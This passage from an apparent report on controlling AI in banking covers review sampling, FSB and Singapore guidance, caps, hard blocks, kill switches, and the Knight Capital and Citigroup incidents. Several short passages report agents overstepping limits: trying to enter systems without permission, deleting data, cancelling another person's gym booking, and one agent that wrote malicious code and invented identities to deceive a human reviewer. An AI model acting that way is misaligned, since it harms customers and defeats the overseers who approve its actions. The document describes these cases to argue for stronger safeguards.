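| 60 | None | 1.21 | 1.3 |

Sorting the files cuts the loss by more than half, even though it lets over 50% more errors through. A manager who counted only those errors would choose the most expensive arrangement in the table.

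According to the formula, the sample of four costs between £130 and £170 a day more than either of the last two options if a unit is £1,000. But five minutes is not long enough to open a borrower's accounts, so the formula probably overstates what such a short check would find. The bank can also use the four full checks to estimate how many errors the unread files contain. Over 60 working days, the officer would find about 10 errors in 240 sampled files. If the drafts got worse and 10% of them contained errors, the officer would find about 21. After one month the figures would be about three and seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

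The bank also has to decide whose losses to count. Wrongly rejecting a routine application may lose the bank £1,000 in interest and deny a small business the loan it needed to survive. Better Markets argues that institutions have the weakest reason to manage risks that fall on others, such as discrimination against rejected applicants. If the bank counted the customer's loss, some routine files would move into the high-stakes group.

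### When the sorting is wrong

Suppose the bank mistakenly swaps one of the six high-stakes files with a routine one. The misplaced file has only a one-in-six chance of being among the four that the officer samples from the routine pile. If this happens every day, the expected loss rises from 1.4 to 2.2. It rises to 2.9 with two misplaced files a day and to 3.7 with three. In this example, sorting is better than giving all 30 files the same 12 minutes as long as the bank misplaces no more than two of the six high-stakes files a day.

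That calculation assumes that misplaced files contain errors no more often than others. The bakery's credit paper shows how the assumption can fail. If the bank treats a loan as routine when the borrower's cash is at least 1.4 times what it owes in a year, the AI-drafted paper's ratio of 1.5 puts the file in the routine pile. The true ratio of 1.125 would have sent the file to the officer, so the error prevents the review that was needed to catch it.

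In 20 working days the bank receives 120 high-stakes files, and about six of them contain an error. If just one of those errors makes its file look routine, the average loss rises to about 2.2 units a day, roughly the same as if the bank misplaced a file at random every day of the month.

The bank can avoid much of this by sorting files on facts that the drafting system can't change, such as the amount requested, the type of collateral and whether the customer is new. It should take these facts from the application and its own records. When the officer samples a routine file, they can also record whether it should have been classed as routine. If several should not have been, the bank should go back to reviewing all files equally until it has fixed the sorting.

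Banks sort whole uses of AI as well as individual files, and the Board warns against judging a use only by how important its task is. It separates materiality, which depends on how much the bank's critical work and legal duties rely on the use, from risk, which also depends on what the system can do. An agent that files documents has low materiality, but if it can also open customers' records, it could do serious harm by going beyond its instructions. Banks often start an AI system on unimportant work and extend it as they gain confidence, so the Board recommends reassessing each use regularly and whenever the bank decides to expand it.

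### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Its 12 practices, four for the whole organisation and eight for managing each AI system from design to retirement, remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Board strengthened its advice on AI agents. CNA reports that the Board now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and that it also calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses.

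InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that the level of oversight depends on how material and risky the use is and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The FSB leaves each institution to choose its own triggers for human approval. For an agent that handles the bakery's application, a bank might require approval before the agent tells the customer about a decision, pays out money or uses a data source the bank has not approved.

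The draft had advised defining actions that are prohibited or that need human approval. The Board added triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must ask a human for help. If a bank sets these conditions in advance, it can test them by running the agent on last year's applications and counting how often it would have asked for help, before customers have to wait for the answers.

A trigger for human review is weaker if it relies on the agent to follow instructions. According to DIGIT, one of the Board's case studies describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A bank should therefore instruct the agent to ask for approval before releasing money, and also set the payment software to block any release without it.

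The Board also dropped its June draft's suggestion that institutions, as they use more agents, adapt their human resources procedures to treat them as "synthetic employees". The final guidance instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

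Where checkpoints belong depends partly on how much a good track record shows. A manager who has watched a new clerk for three months usually checks the clerk less, because people who handle ordinary cases well tend to notice strange ones and ask about them. A clerk told to clear overdue invoices by Friday would probably ask before paying a disputed one. An AI agent with the same goal might pay it, and an update from the agent's supplier could change its behaviour overnight. Three good months are evidence about the agent only for the kinds of case it handled and the version that handled them.

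Treating agents as employees could also weaken maker-checker. The software enforces the rule by comparing user accounts, so if one agent prepares a payment under an analyst's account and another approves it under an officer's, the records list two people. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase recommended that firms make an agent's actions traceable and distinguishable from those of people and ordinary software. If agents have their own identities, the payment system can require a person to complete at least one of the two steps.

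### Objections to the draft

Some respondents thought the June draft might require too much human review, and others thought it required too little. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents banks and securities firms through three regional trade associations, urged the Board to avoid wording that could be read as requiring human oversight of every use. It argued that for low-risk and internal uses, automatic controls, alerts and comparison with other models may work better than manual steps that add no value. It also wanted business departments to be able to test and monitor low-risk uses without risk and compliance staff (the second line).

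The credit officer's day supports GFMA's main point, because checking the 24 routine files as carefully as the others takes time away from the six where errors are expensive. But a bank saves money each time it labels a use low-risk, and the example shows how quickly wrong labels cancel the benefit. If the business department both chooses the label and monitors the use, nobody outside it is likely to find the mistake. The second line could check a sample of the labels without testing every system.

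Better Markets worried that a voluntary menu would let firms justify whatever they were already doing. It wanted a named senior person to answer for the results of every material or high-risk use, even when nobody can explain a particular decision. For agents that act on customers' money or make legally important decisions about customers, it proposed a strong presumption against full autonomy, which a bank could overcome with a compelling written justification. It argued that the risk of a use, not the size of the institution, should determine the minimum level of oversight.

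GFMA and Better Markets agree that controls should be in proportion to risk. But Better Markets would make banks justify letting AI act without human review, while GFMA wanted firms to stay free to choose how they oversee AI. Requiring a written justification seems a small burden where the case for autonomy is strong. A bank that blocks suspicious payments automatically could show that each hour of delay costs thousands of pounds and that staff can lift a mistaken block the same day. It would be much harder to justify letting an agent refuse mortgages without review.

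AI Standards Lab raised the problem that the Board's practice on human oversight assumes a steady supply of people capable of it, while AI may erode the skills they need. Neither position solves this. Skill loss is a particular risk when checkpoints handle only exceptions, because reviewers no longer see ordinary cases and may forget what one looks like. The officer's four full checks of routine files provide useful practice as well as data.

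### Singapore's guidelines and the EU's legal duty

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions it regulates. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, the complexity of the technology and how far the institution relies on it. The rating would determine the strength of controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. Institutions would have 12 months to comply after the Authority issued the final version.

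Breaching its guidelines generally carries no penalty in itself, but the Authority can consider an institution's compliance when it assesses how risky that institution is. The Authority also works with the industry to put the guidelines into practice. According to the Financial Stability Board, it convened a consortium called Project MindForge in 2023, which produced a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026.

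Rating how heavily a bank relies on AI helps in judging its human checkpoints. If a credit officer approves every AI-drafted file but spends 12 minutes on each and changes almost nothing, the bank relies heavily on the AI, even though the officer formally makes the decision. The reliance rating should reflect that.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In banking, these are mainly systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It would also exclude a system that scored the bakery's loan application, because the borrower is a company, but would normally include one that scored the baker's application for a personal loan.

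Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design a high-risk AI system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring system has to meet both requirements.

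The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 because the technical standards companies need to follow were not ready. A bank in the EU can use the extra time to check whether its reviewers have the authority that Article 26 requires, for instance by counting how often managers reversed officers who had overruled the AI.

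Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* describes the Board's draft as consistent with the EU's rules on human oversight and likely to influence supervisors, although it is not binding. The main difference is what an individual borrower can count on. The Act gives regulators a law to enforce, while the Board and the Singaporean authority cover many more uses, including corporate loans and fraud detection. None of the three specifies how long a check should take or what share of errors a reviewer should catch.

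### Measuring a checkpoint

A bank can assess a checkpoint by recording the share of items that reviewers change, the share of planted errors they catch, and the delay the checkpoint adds. Each figure can be misleading on its own.

Suppose two officers each correct an error in 3% of the files they review. The bank has planted errors in some of their other files. One officer catches 86% of these and the other catches 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rates, the share of files that leave with an error is:

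share corrected × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate

The first officer misses errors in an estimated 0.5% of files (3% × 0.14 / 0.86), and the second in 4.5% (3% × 0.60 / 0.40). Their records of changes look identical, but about nine times as many errors get past the second officer. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

The bank should also count only changes that correct an error. Officers rewrite sentences, add conditions out of habit and sometimes replace a good recommendation with a worse one, as the officers at the Chinese lender did on some loans. A reviewer who feels watched can make more changes without catching more errors. The Financial Stability Board suggests that institutions analyse how people override AI and investigate both consistent approval without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and frequent overrides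 that may be a sign the system is pursuing the wrong aims.

To measure delay, the bank should time each item from when the draft is ready until the decision takes effect, because an officer may spend 30 minutes on a file that waited two days.

Without any review, the bank would lose 7.2 units a day on the 30 files. The officer's four hours on high-stakes files prevent about 5.6 units of that loss, while the two hours on routine files prevent less than 0.2. At £1,000 a unit, the reviews save about £5,600 and £170 a day respectively. If the officer has a busy week, the routine sample should shrink first. But if the bank drops the sample, it will no longer know when the routine files have become dangerous.

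A trial gives better evidence where mistakes are easy to correct. For a month, the bank could choose half of its routine letters at random, send them without prior review and check them afterwards to the same standard. Comparing the two halves would show how many errors the checkpoint stops and how long it delays letters. A bank should not run such a trial on £50 million loans, because a single missed error could lose the bank more than the findings are worth.

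### Reviewers who carry the blame

Banks keep some checkpoints that catch almost nothing because they want a named person responsible for the decision. These checkpoints can still be worthwhile because they give customers someone to appeal to and auditors someone to question, and an analyst may prepare a paper more carefully if a colleague has to sign it. But the person who signs should be able to affect the result. The Financial Stability Board describes meaningful oversight as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

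The officer with 30 files a day has little of any of these. At 12 minutes each, the officer signs 600 files in 20 working days and misses errors in about 13. When one of those loans fails, the record will include the officer's approval, but not the manager's decision about how many files one person should clear or someone else's choice of the AI system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Reviewers in that position may also protect themselves. An officer who is blamed for bad loans but gets no credit for good ones has reason to refuse any applicant whose file raises a question, so a customer can be denied a loan because of how the bank staffed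 the review.

Better Markets' proposal for a named senior owner would place responsibility closer to the people who can change the process. The head of lending can hire reviewers, reduce the number of drafts or withdraw the system. The officer should still answer for carelessness, such as approving a file without opening it when there was time to read it. The bank can distinguish carelessness from lack of time if it records how many files each officer had and how long each check took. It should also let officers refuse to sign when they have too little time, and send those refusals to the head of lending.

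A nominal signature also distorts the bank's estimate of its risk. The Board recommends assessing the risk of an AI use before and after controls. If a bank assumes that its officers catch 86% of errors when they catch none, it will underestimate the number of errors that escape by a factor of about seven. The bank should therefore count a signature that exists only for accountability as catching no errors, whatever its other merits.

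EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was making such a decision when it produced a credit score that a lender relied on heavily, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan. A bank whose officers almost always follow an AI's score could face a similar argument now, well before the postponed duties of the AI Act apply.

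## Automatic limits for systems that act faster than people

A human checkpoint works only if someone can act before the harm occurs. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an AI agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". She expects agents to trade, shop for consumers and search for weaknesses in computer systems, and said that regulators did not write their rules with such agents in mind.

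Members of the AI Consortium, a group of people from banks, insurers and technology companies, have expressed the same doubt. Breeden co-chairs the group with an official from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In February some members said that keeping a human in the loop might become harder as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with markets, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In June members noted that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. The June minutes record members' views, not Bank or FCA policy.

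Suppose an AI agent normally pays 100 suppliers an hour, at £2,000 each, and a fault makes it repeat old payments at 100 a minute. If the employee watching it needs ten minutes to notice, understand and stop the fault, the agent will have paid out £2 million. An automatic limit of £300,000 an hour would stop the agent within 90 seconds, even if nobody was watching.

### Caps on value and number

That £300,000 limit is a cap on what an agent may do in a given period. The business usually proposes it and the risk department approves it. Software keeps a running total and refuses any action that would take it over the cap. The bank can base the figure on past activity. If the busiest hour of the last year came to £260,000, a cap of £300,000 would rarely interrupt normal work.

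A bank needs to cap the total each agent can send as well as each payment, because an agent with a £50,000 limit per payment can still send £2 million in 40 payments. It also needs a cap on the total across all its agents, because ten agents with total caps of £300,000 each can send £3 million between them.

Caps on the number of actions are useful when each action costs little. In the earlier example of a faulty update that blocked 100,000 customers at a cost of £200 each, a cap of 2,000 blocks an hour would have limited the first hour's cost to £400,000. But during a real wave of fraud, the same cap would leave later victims unprotected until someone raised it. The bank has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop when it reaches the cap or ask a person.

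A cap doesn't detect mistakes. An agent that pays £250,000 an hour to the wrong supplier stays within its limit all day.

### Hard blocks and narrow permissions

A hard block stops an action that meets a condition the bank has set, such as a payment larger than the signed loan agreement allows. The person or agent making the payment can dismiss a warning but cannot override a hard block. Only someone with separate authority can change the limit.

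A hard block fails if the agent can go around it. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary by a security specialist, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. Similarly, a brokerage's server has to enforce order limits, because an agent that sends orders straight to the server would bypass a limit that exists only on the trader's screen.

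Permissions limit which systems and accounts an agent can reach and which actions it can take. Technology and security staff usually grant them at the request of the business. Any attempt by the agent to go beyond its permissions is refused. An agent that can read the payment system but not write to it cannot send money, even if it misreads its instructions.

Permissions tend to fail because they accumulate. An agent that drafts invoices gets permission to add new suppliers, and later to release payments. It can then do alone what maker-checker controls divide between two people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes this as a greater danger than invented figures. Permissions also fail when an agent uses a person's login, because the bank then sees only the person. Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, advised consumers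 in November 2026 not to give agents their login details, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. Chia said that when they do, the bank cannot tell whether the agent is acting within its instructions.

### Separating the model from the software that acts

Unlike ordinary software that applies a fixed rule, a language model can respond differently to the same request. The Consortium discussed "execution boundaries", controls that separate the model's reasoning from the software that carries out an action. Engineers build the boundary, and the bank's risk staff should agree on the conditions for passing it.

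For the bakery's loan, the model would fill in a form with the payee, the amount and the reason. A separate program would compare the form with the signed agreement and the officer's approval. Only that program would hold the credentials for the payment system. If the model entered £2.2 million or a different account, the program would reject the payment.

The boundary gives little protection if the agent can edit the records that the program reads. It can also fail if the agent changes a payment after a person has approved it. The approval should therefore cover one exact amount, recipient and account, so that any change cancels it. Even then, the program checks only whether the payment matches the decision. It would send the approved £2 million to the bakery even if the credit paper had counted a warehouse sale as regular income.

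### Kill switches

A kill switch shuts down a whole system. The bank decides who may use it and whether software can also trigger it, for instance when an agent's error rate passes a threshold. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately.

Staff are slow to use a manual switch if they aren't sure they are allowed to. Stopping a healthy system annoys customers and may look like panic, so an employee who sees something odd will often investigate first. The bank can reduce this hesitation by writing down the conditions for stopping and promising not to punish people who follow them.

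Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. In February, members of the Consortium gave the example of a switch that turns off a faulty system but obstructs payments across the financial system. An agent might be stopped after it has taken money from one account but before it has credited another. It is safer to block new payments, let software finish or reverse those already under way, and have staff ready to continue by hand. Members also warned that agents may act too quickly for kill switches to work as intended, which is a reason to combine the switches with caps.

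### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, which did not use AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the router lost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

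In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers in stages over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

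From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders reached the eighth server and started a function that no longer stopped when it should. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

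Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, so Knight had people on the loop. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made Power Peg run on those servers too.

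Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have tripped almost immediately. A check comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered would have been better, since it could have stopped the first excess order without a dollar limit. The SEC noted that Knight had no such check.

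A kill switch would have helped less but was still worth having. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the router after five minutes instead of 45 would have prevented most of the loss, though it would have delayed some customers' orders. The SEC found that technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added controls for that desk without checking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

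### Citigroup's London desk, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a London trader made the original mistake, and automatic limits stopped most of the resulting order. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

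The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader checked the order but missed the error. One field should have displayed the basket's value, but the index price feed was unavailable. The software instead used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the others with one click. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

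| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on single stocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | | $1.4 billion |

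The software was set to sell the shares in small pieces over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the order, and managed to cancel it at 9:10 after several attempts. By then a broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

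People were also monitoring orders in this case, but the desk that normally did so had handed over to another desk because of staff leave, eight minutes before the order went in. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. It telephoned trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose system filtered out all but eight of those alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

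The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but nobody had installed it in London. London's main hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most of the orders passed.

Citigroup blocked orders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95% of a stock's average daily trading. The FCA found that the same limit would also have cancelled every order in this basket. Unlike a fixed $2 billion limit, this one adjusts to the size of each company.

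London had a warning for baskets above $100 million, but the system could not calculate the total without an index price, so it displayed a message about missing data instead. A hard block that depended on the same price might have failed in the same way. The block should either refuse any order it cannot value or calculate the total by adding up the individual orders, as the final confirmation box did.

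Another limit had become too loose. Citigroup's software suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it for two years, and on 2 May the software suspended only eight orders. Banks could avoid this by setting loosened limits to return to their old level on a fixed date unless someone renews the change.

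After the incident, Citigroup set a $4 billion block on baskets in London and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. These blocks would stop another $444 billion basket, but a trader who entered $580 million instead of $58 million would probably still see only warnings. A bank that gives an AI agent the trader's job should not rely on warnings the agent can dismiss, and should set its hard blocks closer to the normal size of a trade.

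### Singapore's framework for checking each action

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposed design that combines several of these limits. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped develop SAFR, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

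SAFR puts a check between an agent's decision and its execution. A structured record sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components that process this record. The first confirms that the agent is on the institution's register. The second holds the rules that apply, drawn from the law, the institution's policies, the product's terms and the customer's instructions. The third compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The fourth keeps a log that shows any later changes to it.

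The table applies the outcomes to an agent handling the bakery's loan.

| Outcome | What happens | Possible use for the bakery's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The agent asks the bakery for missing accounts |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | The agent orders a valuation from a firm it has not used before |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | The agent asks to release the £2 million |
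| Deny | The action does not happen | The agent tries to pay an account that is not in the loan agreement |

According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can build the check into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or place a gateway between the agent and other systems to intercept its requests. The gateway looks safer because a faulty or manipulated agent might act without producing a record, but the gateway protects only against requests that pass through it. In both versions the agent supplies the stated reason for an action, so the rules should rely on facts from the institution's own records.

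An engine that checks actions one at a time might have let through all of Knight's 4 million trades, because most were unremarkable individually. SAFR would need rules that count totals and compare them with customers' orders. Each action that SAFR escalates also takes up reviewers' time, so if the rules escalate too much, the bank returns to the queue that automation was supposed to remove.

Institutions have tried SAFR in payments, wealth management and work with clients, but Rajah & Tann Asia's summary gives no figures for how many wrong actions SAFR stopped. The Authority has since released a reference version of the software for others to test, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*.

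In November Chia announced a "know your agent" protocol, through which a bank would learn whom an agent represents and what it may do. The Authority will also run a trial in which agents manage companies' cash. Each company will set its agent's instructions, while the bank sets the controls and the terms for accepting them, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. This division partly answers Chia's question of who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. A company could reasonably be responsible for bad instructions, and a bank for accepting an action that its controls should have blocked.

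### Containing a failure

Limits sometimes fail, so a bank also needs a plan for what to do next. A working group of the Consortium proposed four steps in June:

1. Identify what type of failure has occurred.
2. Detect how it shows up in practice, using signals that staff or software can observe.
3. Identify the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it.
4. Apply controls, decided in advance, to contain it.

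Knight Capital's router sent out a flood of duplicate orders. The warning sign was that it was sending orders for far more shares than customers had requested. The minimum evidence needed was which server had sent them, and the control would have been to disconnect the router.

The sequence suits a slow failure, such as a chatbot that has begun to quote the wrong overdraft rate. In a fast failure, if staff diagnose the problem before containing it, the bank may lose most of the money in the meantime. Knight's technicians tried to diagnose a system while it was running, and their mistaken repair made the failure worse. If a bank works through the first three steps during exercises, its software can contain a fast failure as soon as the signal appears, and staff can diagnose it afterwards. The Consortium's members also favoured simulated crises, partly as an alternative to relying on a human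 in the loop.

### What AI agents have done so far

Detailed public accounts of AI agents failing inside banks in 2025 and 2026 are scarce. One of the better-known cases involving a bank's AI is about staffing. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 jobs after introducing an automated voice assistant, then reversed the decision in August 2025. The bank had said the assistant reduced calls, while the staff union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer them. The bank misjudged how much work the assistant could replace, but the assistant did not exceed its authority.

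Few agents have had much opportunity to lose money, because few firms yet let them trade or make payments. Failures may also stay private, and members of the Consortium called for more standard reporting of AI incidents so that firms can learn from one another. Official accounts can take more than a year. The SEC published its order on Knight 14 months after the event, and the FCA took two years in the Citigroup case, so there might not be a full public account of a serious failure in late 2026 until 2028.

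The better evidence comes from tests outside banking. SC Media reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs with agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. On 22 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during testing, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. Researchers design tests like these to provoke bad behaviour, so 19 in 122 is not an estimate of how often a bank's payment agent would misbehave. The results do show that agents sometimes try to get around controls, including human reviewers, which Knight's old software did not do when it ran out of control.

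### When many firms' agents react alike

Every limit described so far protects one firm from its own systems. Forty firms might each let their trading agents sell up to £50 million of a particular bond in a day. If news leads all of them to sell the maximum, £2 billion of the bond comes to market. If buyers normally take £500 million a day, the price falls sharply, although every firm has stayed within its cap. No firm can see the total, and none has much reason to lower its own cap for the sake of the others.

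Automatic limits that make sense for each firm can together worsen a market fall. On 6 May 2010 a US fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts tied to the level of the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price or time. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, found that high-speed traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume and made the program sell faster. As prices fell, many firms' automated systems paused, as intended, and so few buyers were left that some shares briefly traded for a penny.

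Members of the Consortium distinguished fast contagion, such as an outage at a shared AI supplier that spreads within minutes, from slow contagion, in which similar errors build up across firms and become visible only when someone compares them. At their February meeting, they noted that failures can be correlated even among firms that use different models, because the firms may share suppliers, infrastructure and weak points. Buying from several AI developers therefore gives only partial protection.

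Customers' AI agents could have a similar effect on deposits. Chia said in October that agents may move money faster in response to smaller differences in what banks offer. If the agents of 500,000 customers each moved £4,000 out on the same morning, a bank would lose £2 billion, even though each transfer was small and properly authorised. A cap on each customer's transfers would not prevent this. A kill switch on withdrawals would stop it, but customers would probably take it as a sign that the bank was failing. The bank would do better to arrange emergency borrowing beforehand, which Silicon Valley Bank had not done.

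### Market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. Exchanges operate it under rules that regulators approve. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange gave buyers time to return, and the price of the futures began to recover.

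When AI agents are trading, the main benefit of a longer halt is that it gives people time to intervene. Fifteen minutes is enough to switch off a faulty agent, though perhaps not to find the fault. But if the agents resume trading with the same instructions and receive the same news, they may start selling again.

A badly chosen threshold can also encourage the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Once prices approached the first threshold, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. Regulators withdrew the rule that week.

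Many failures at single firms also do not trigger circuit breakers. The fall of just over 4% during Citigroup's incident would not have reached the first American threshold. Knight's trades moved dozens of shares by more than 10% without moving the whole market nearly that far.

### What simulations have found

The evidence on whether AI agents would herd, meaning copy one another's trades or react in the same way, is limited and partly reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value, saw how others had traded, and decided whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clues than people had, and followed the crowd less. But when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise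 profit, the models could herd where following others was the best strategy.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market and instructed models to act as different kinds of investor. The models closely followed their assigned strategies, and the market produced some familiar patterns, including bubbles. Lopez-Lira warned that similar models given similar prompts could trade alike. If so, supervisors would learn more by comparing the instructions firms give their agents than by checking which developers' models the firms use.

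Both studies used models that are now old, in markets far simpler than real ones. Neither shows what agents would do when they manage large sums, have caps of their own and can see other agents selling in a panic. The Bank of England is working on this with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. In Project Logos, they observe language-model agents in a simulated market to learn which design features lead to herding. Breeden described it in June as an experiment still in progress and gave no results.

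The project could also test remedies. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, suggested exploring how agents' objectives could take account of public policy. For example, an agent might sell more slowly when the market is already falling. A firm that did this alone would probably lose money to faster rivals, so regulators might have to require it of every firm. In the June speech, Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide control, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Unless this control could identify which orders came from agents, it would have to halt human traders as well. Identifying those orders is easier if each agent has its own identity.

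## Approving and changing AI systems at a controllable pace

Caps, permissions and kill switches limit what an AI system can do once it is running. A bank also has to decide whether to deploy the system, and decide again each time someone changes it. Banks already do this for statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. This is part of model risk management, the procedures for testing, approving, monitoring and retiring models. Generative AI fits these procedures badly, mainly because it can change without any action by the bank.

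### One drafting tool, from inventory to re-approval

Suppose the bakery's bank wants a tool that drafts credit papers. The lending department first enters it in the model inventory, a register of every model the bank uses or is developing. The entry lists the tool's owner, purpose, supplier and permissions. If a supplier later reports a fault in a model, the bank can use the inventory to find the tools that depend on that model.

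The bank then rates the tool's materiality, meaning the harm that an error in this use could do. A tool that drafts papers for £3 billion of business loans rates high, but the same tool rates low if it only summarises staff meetings. The rating determines how much testing the tool gets.

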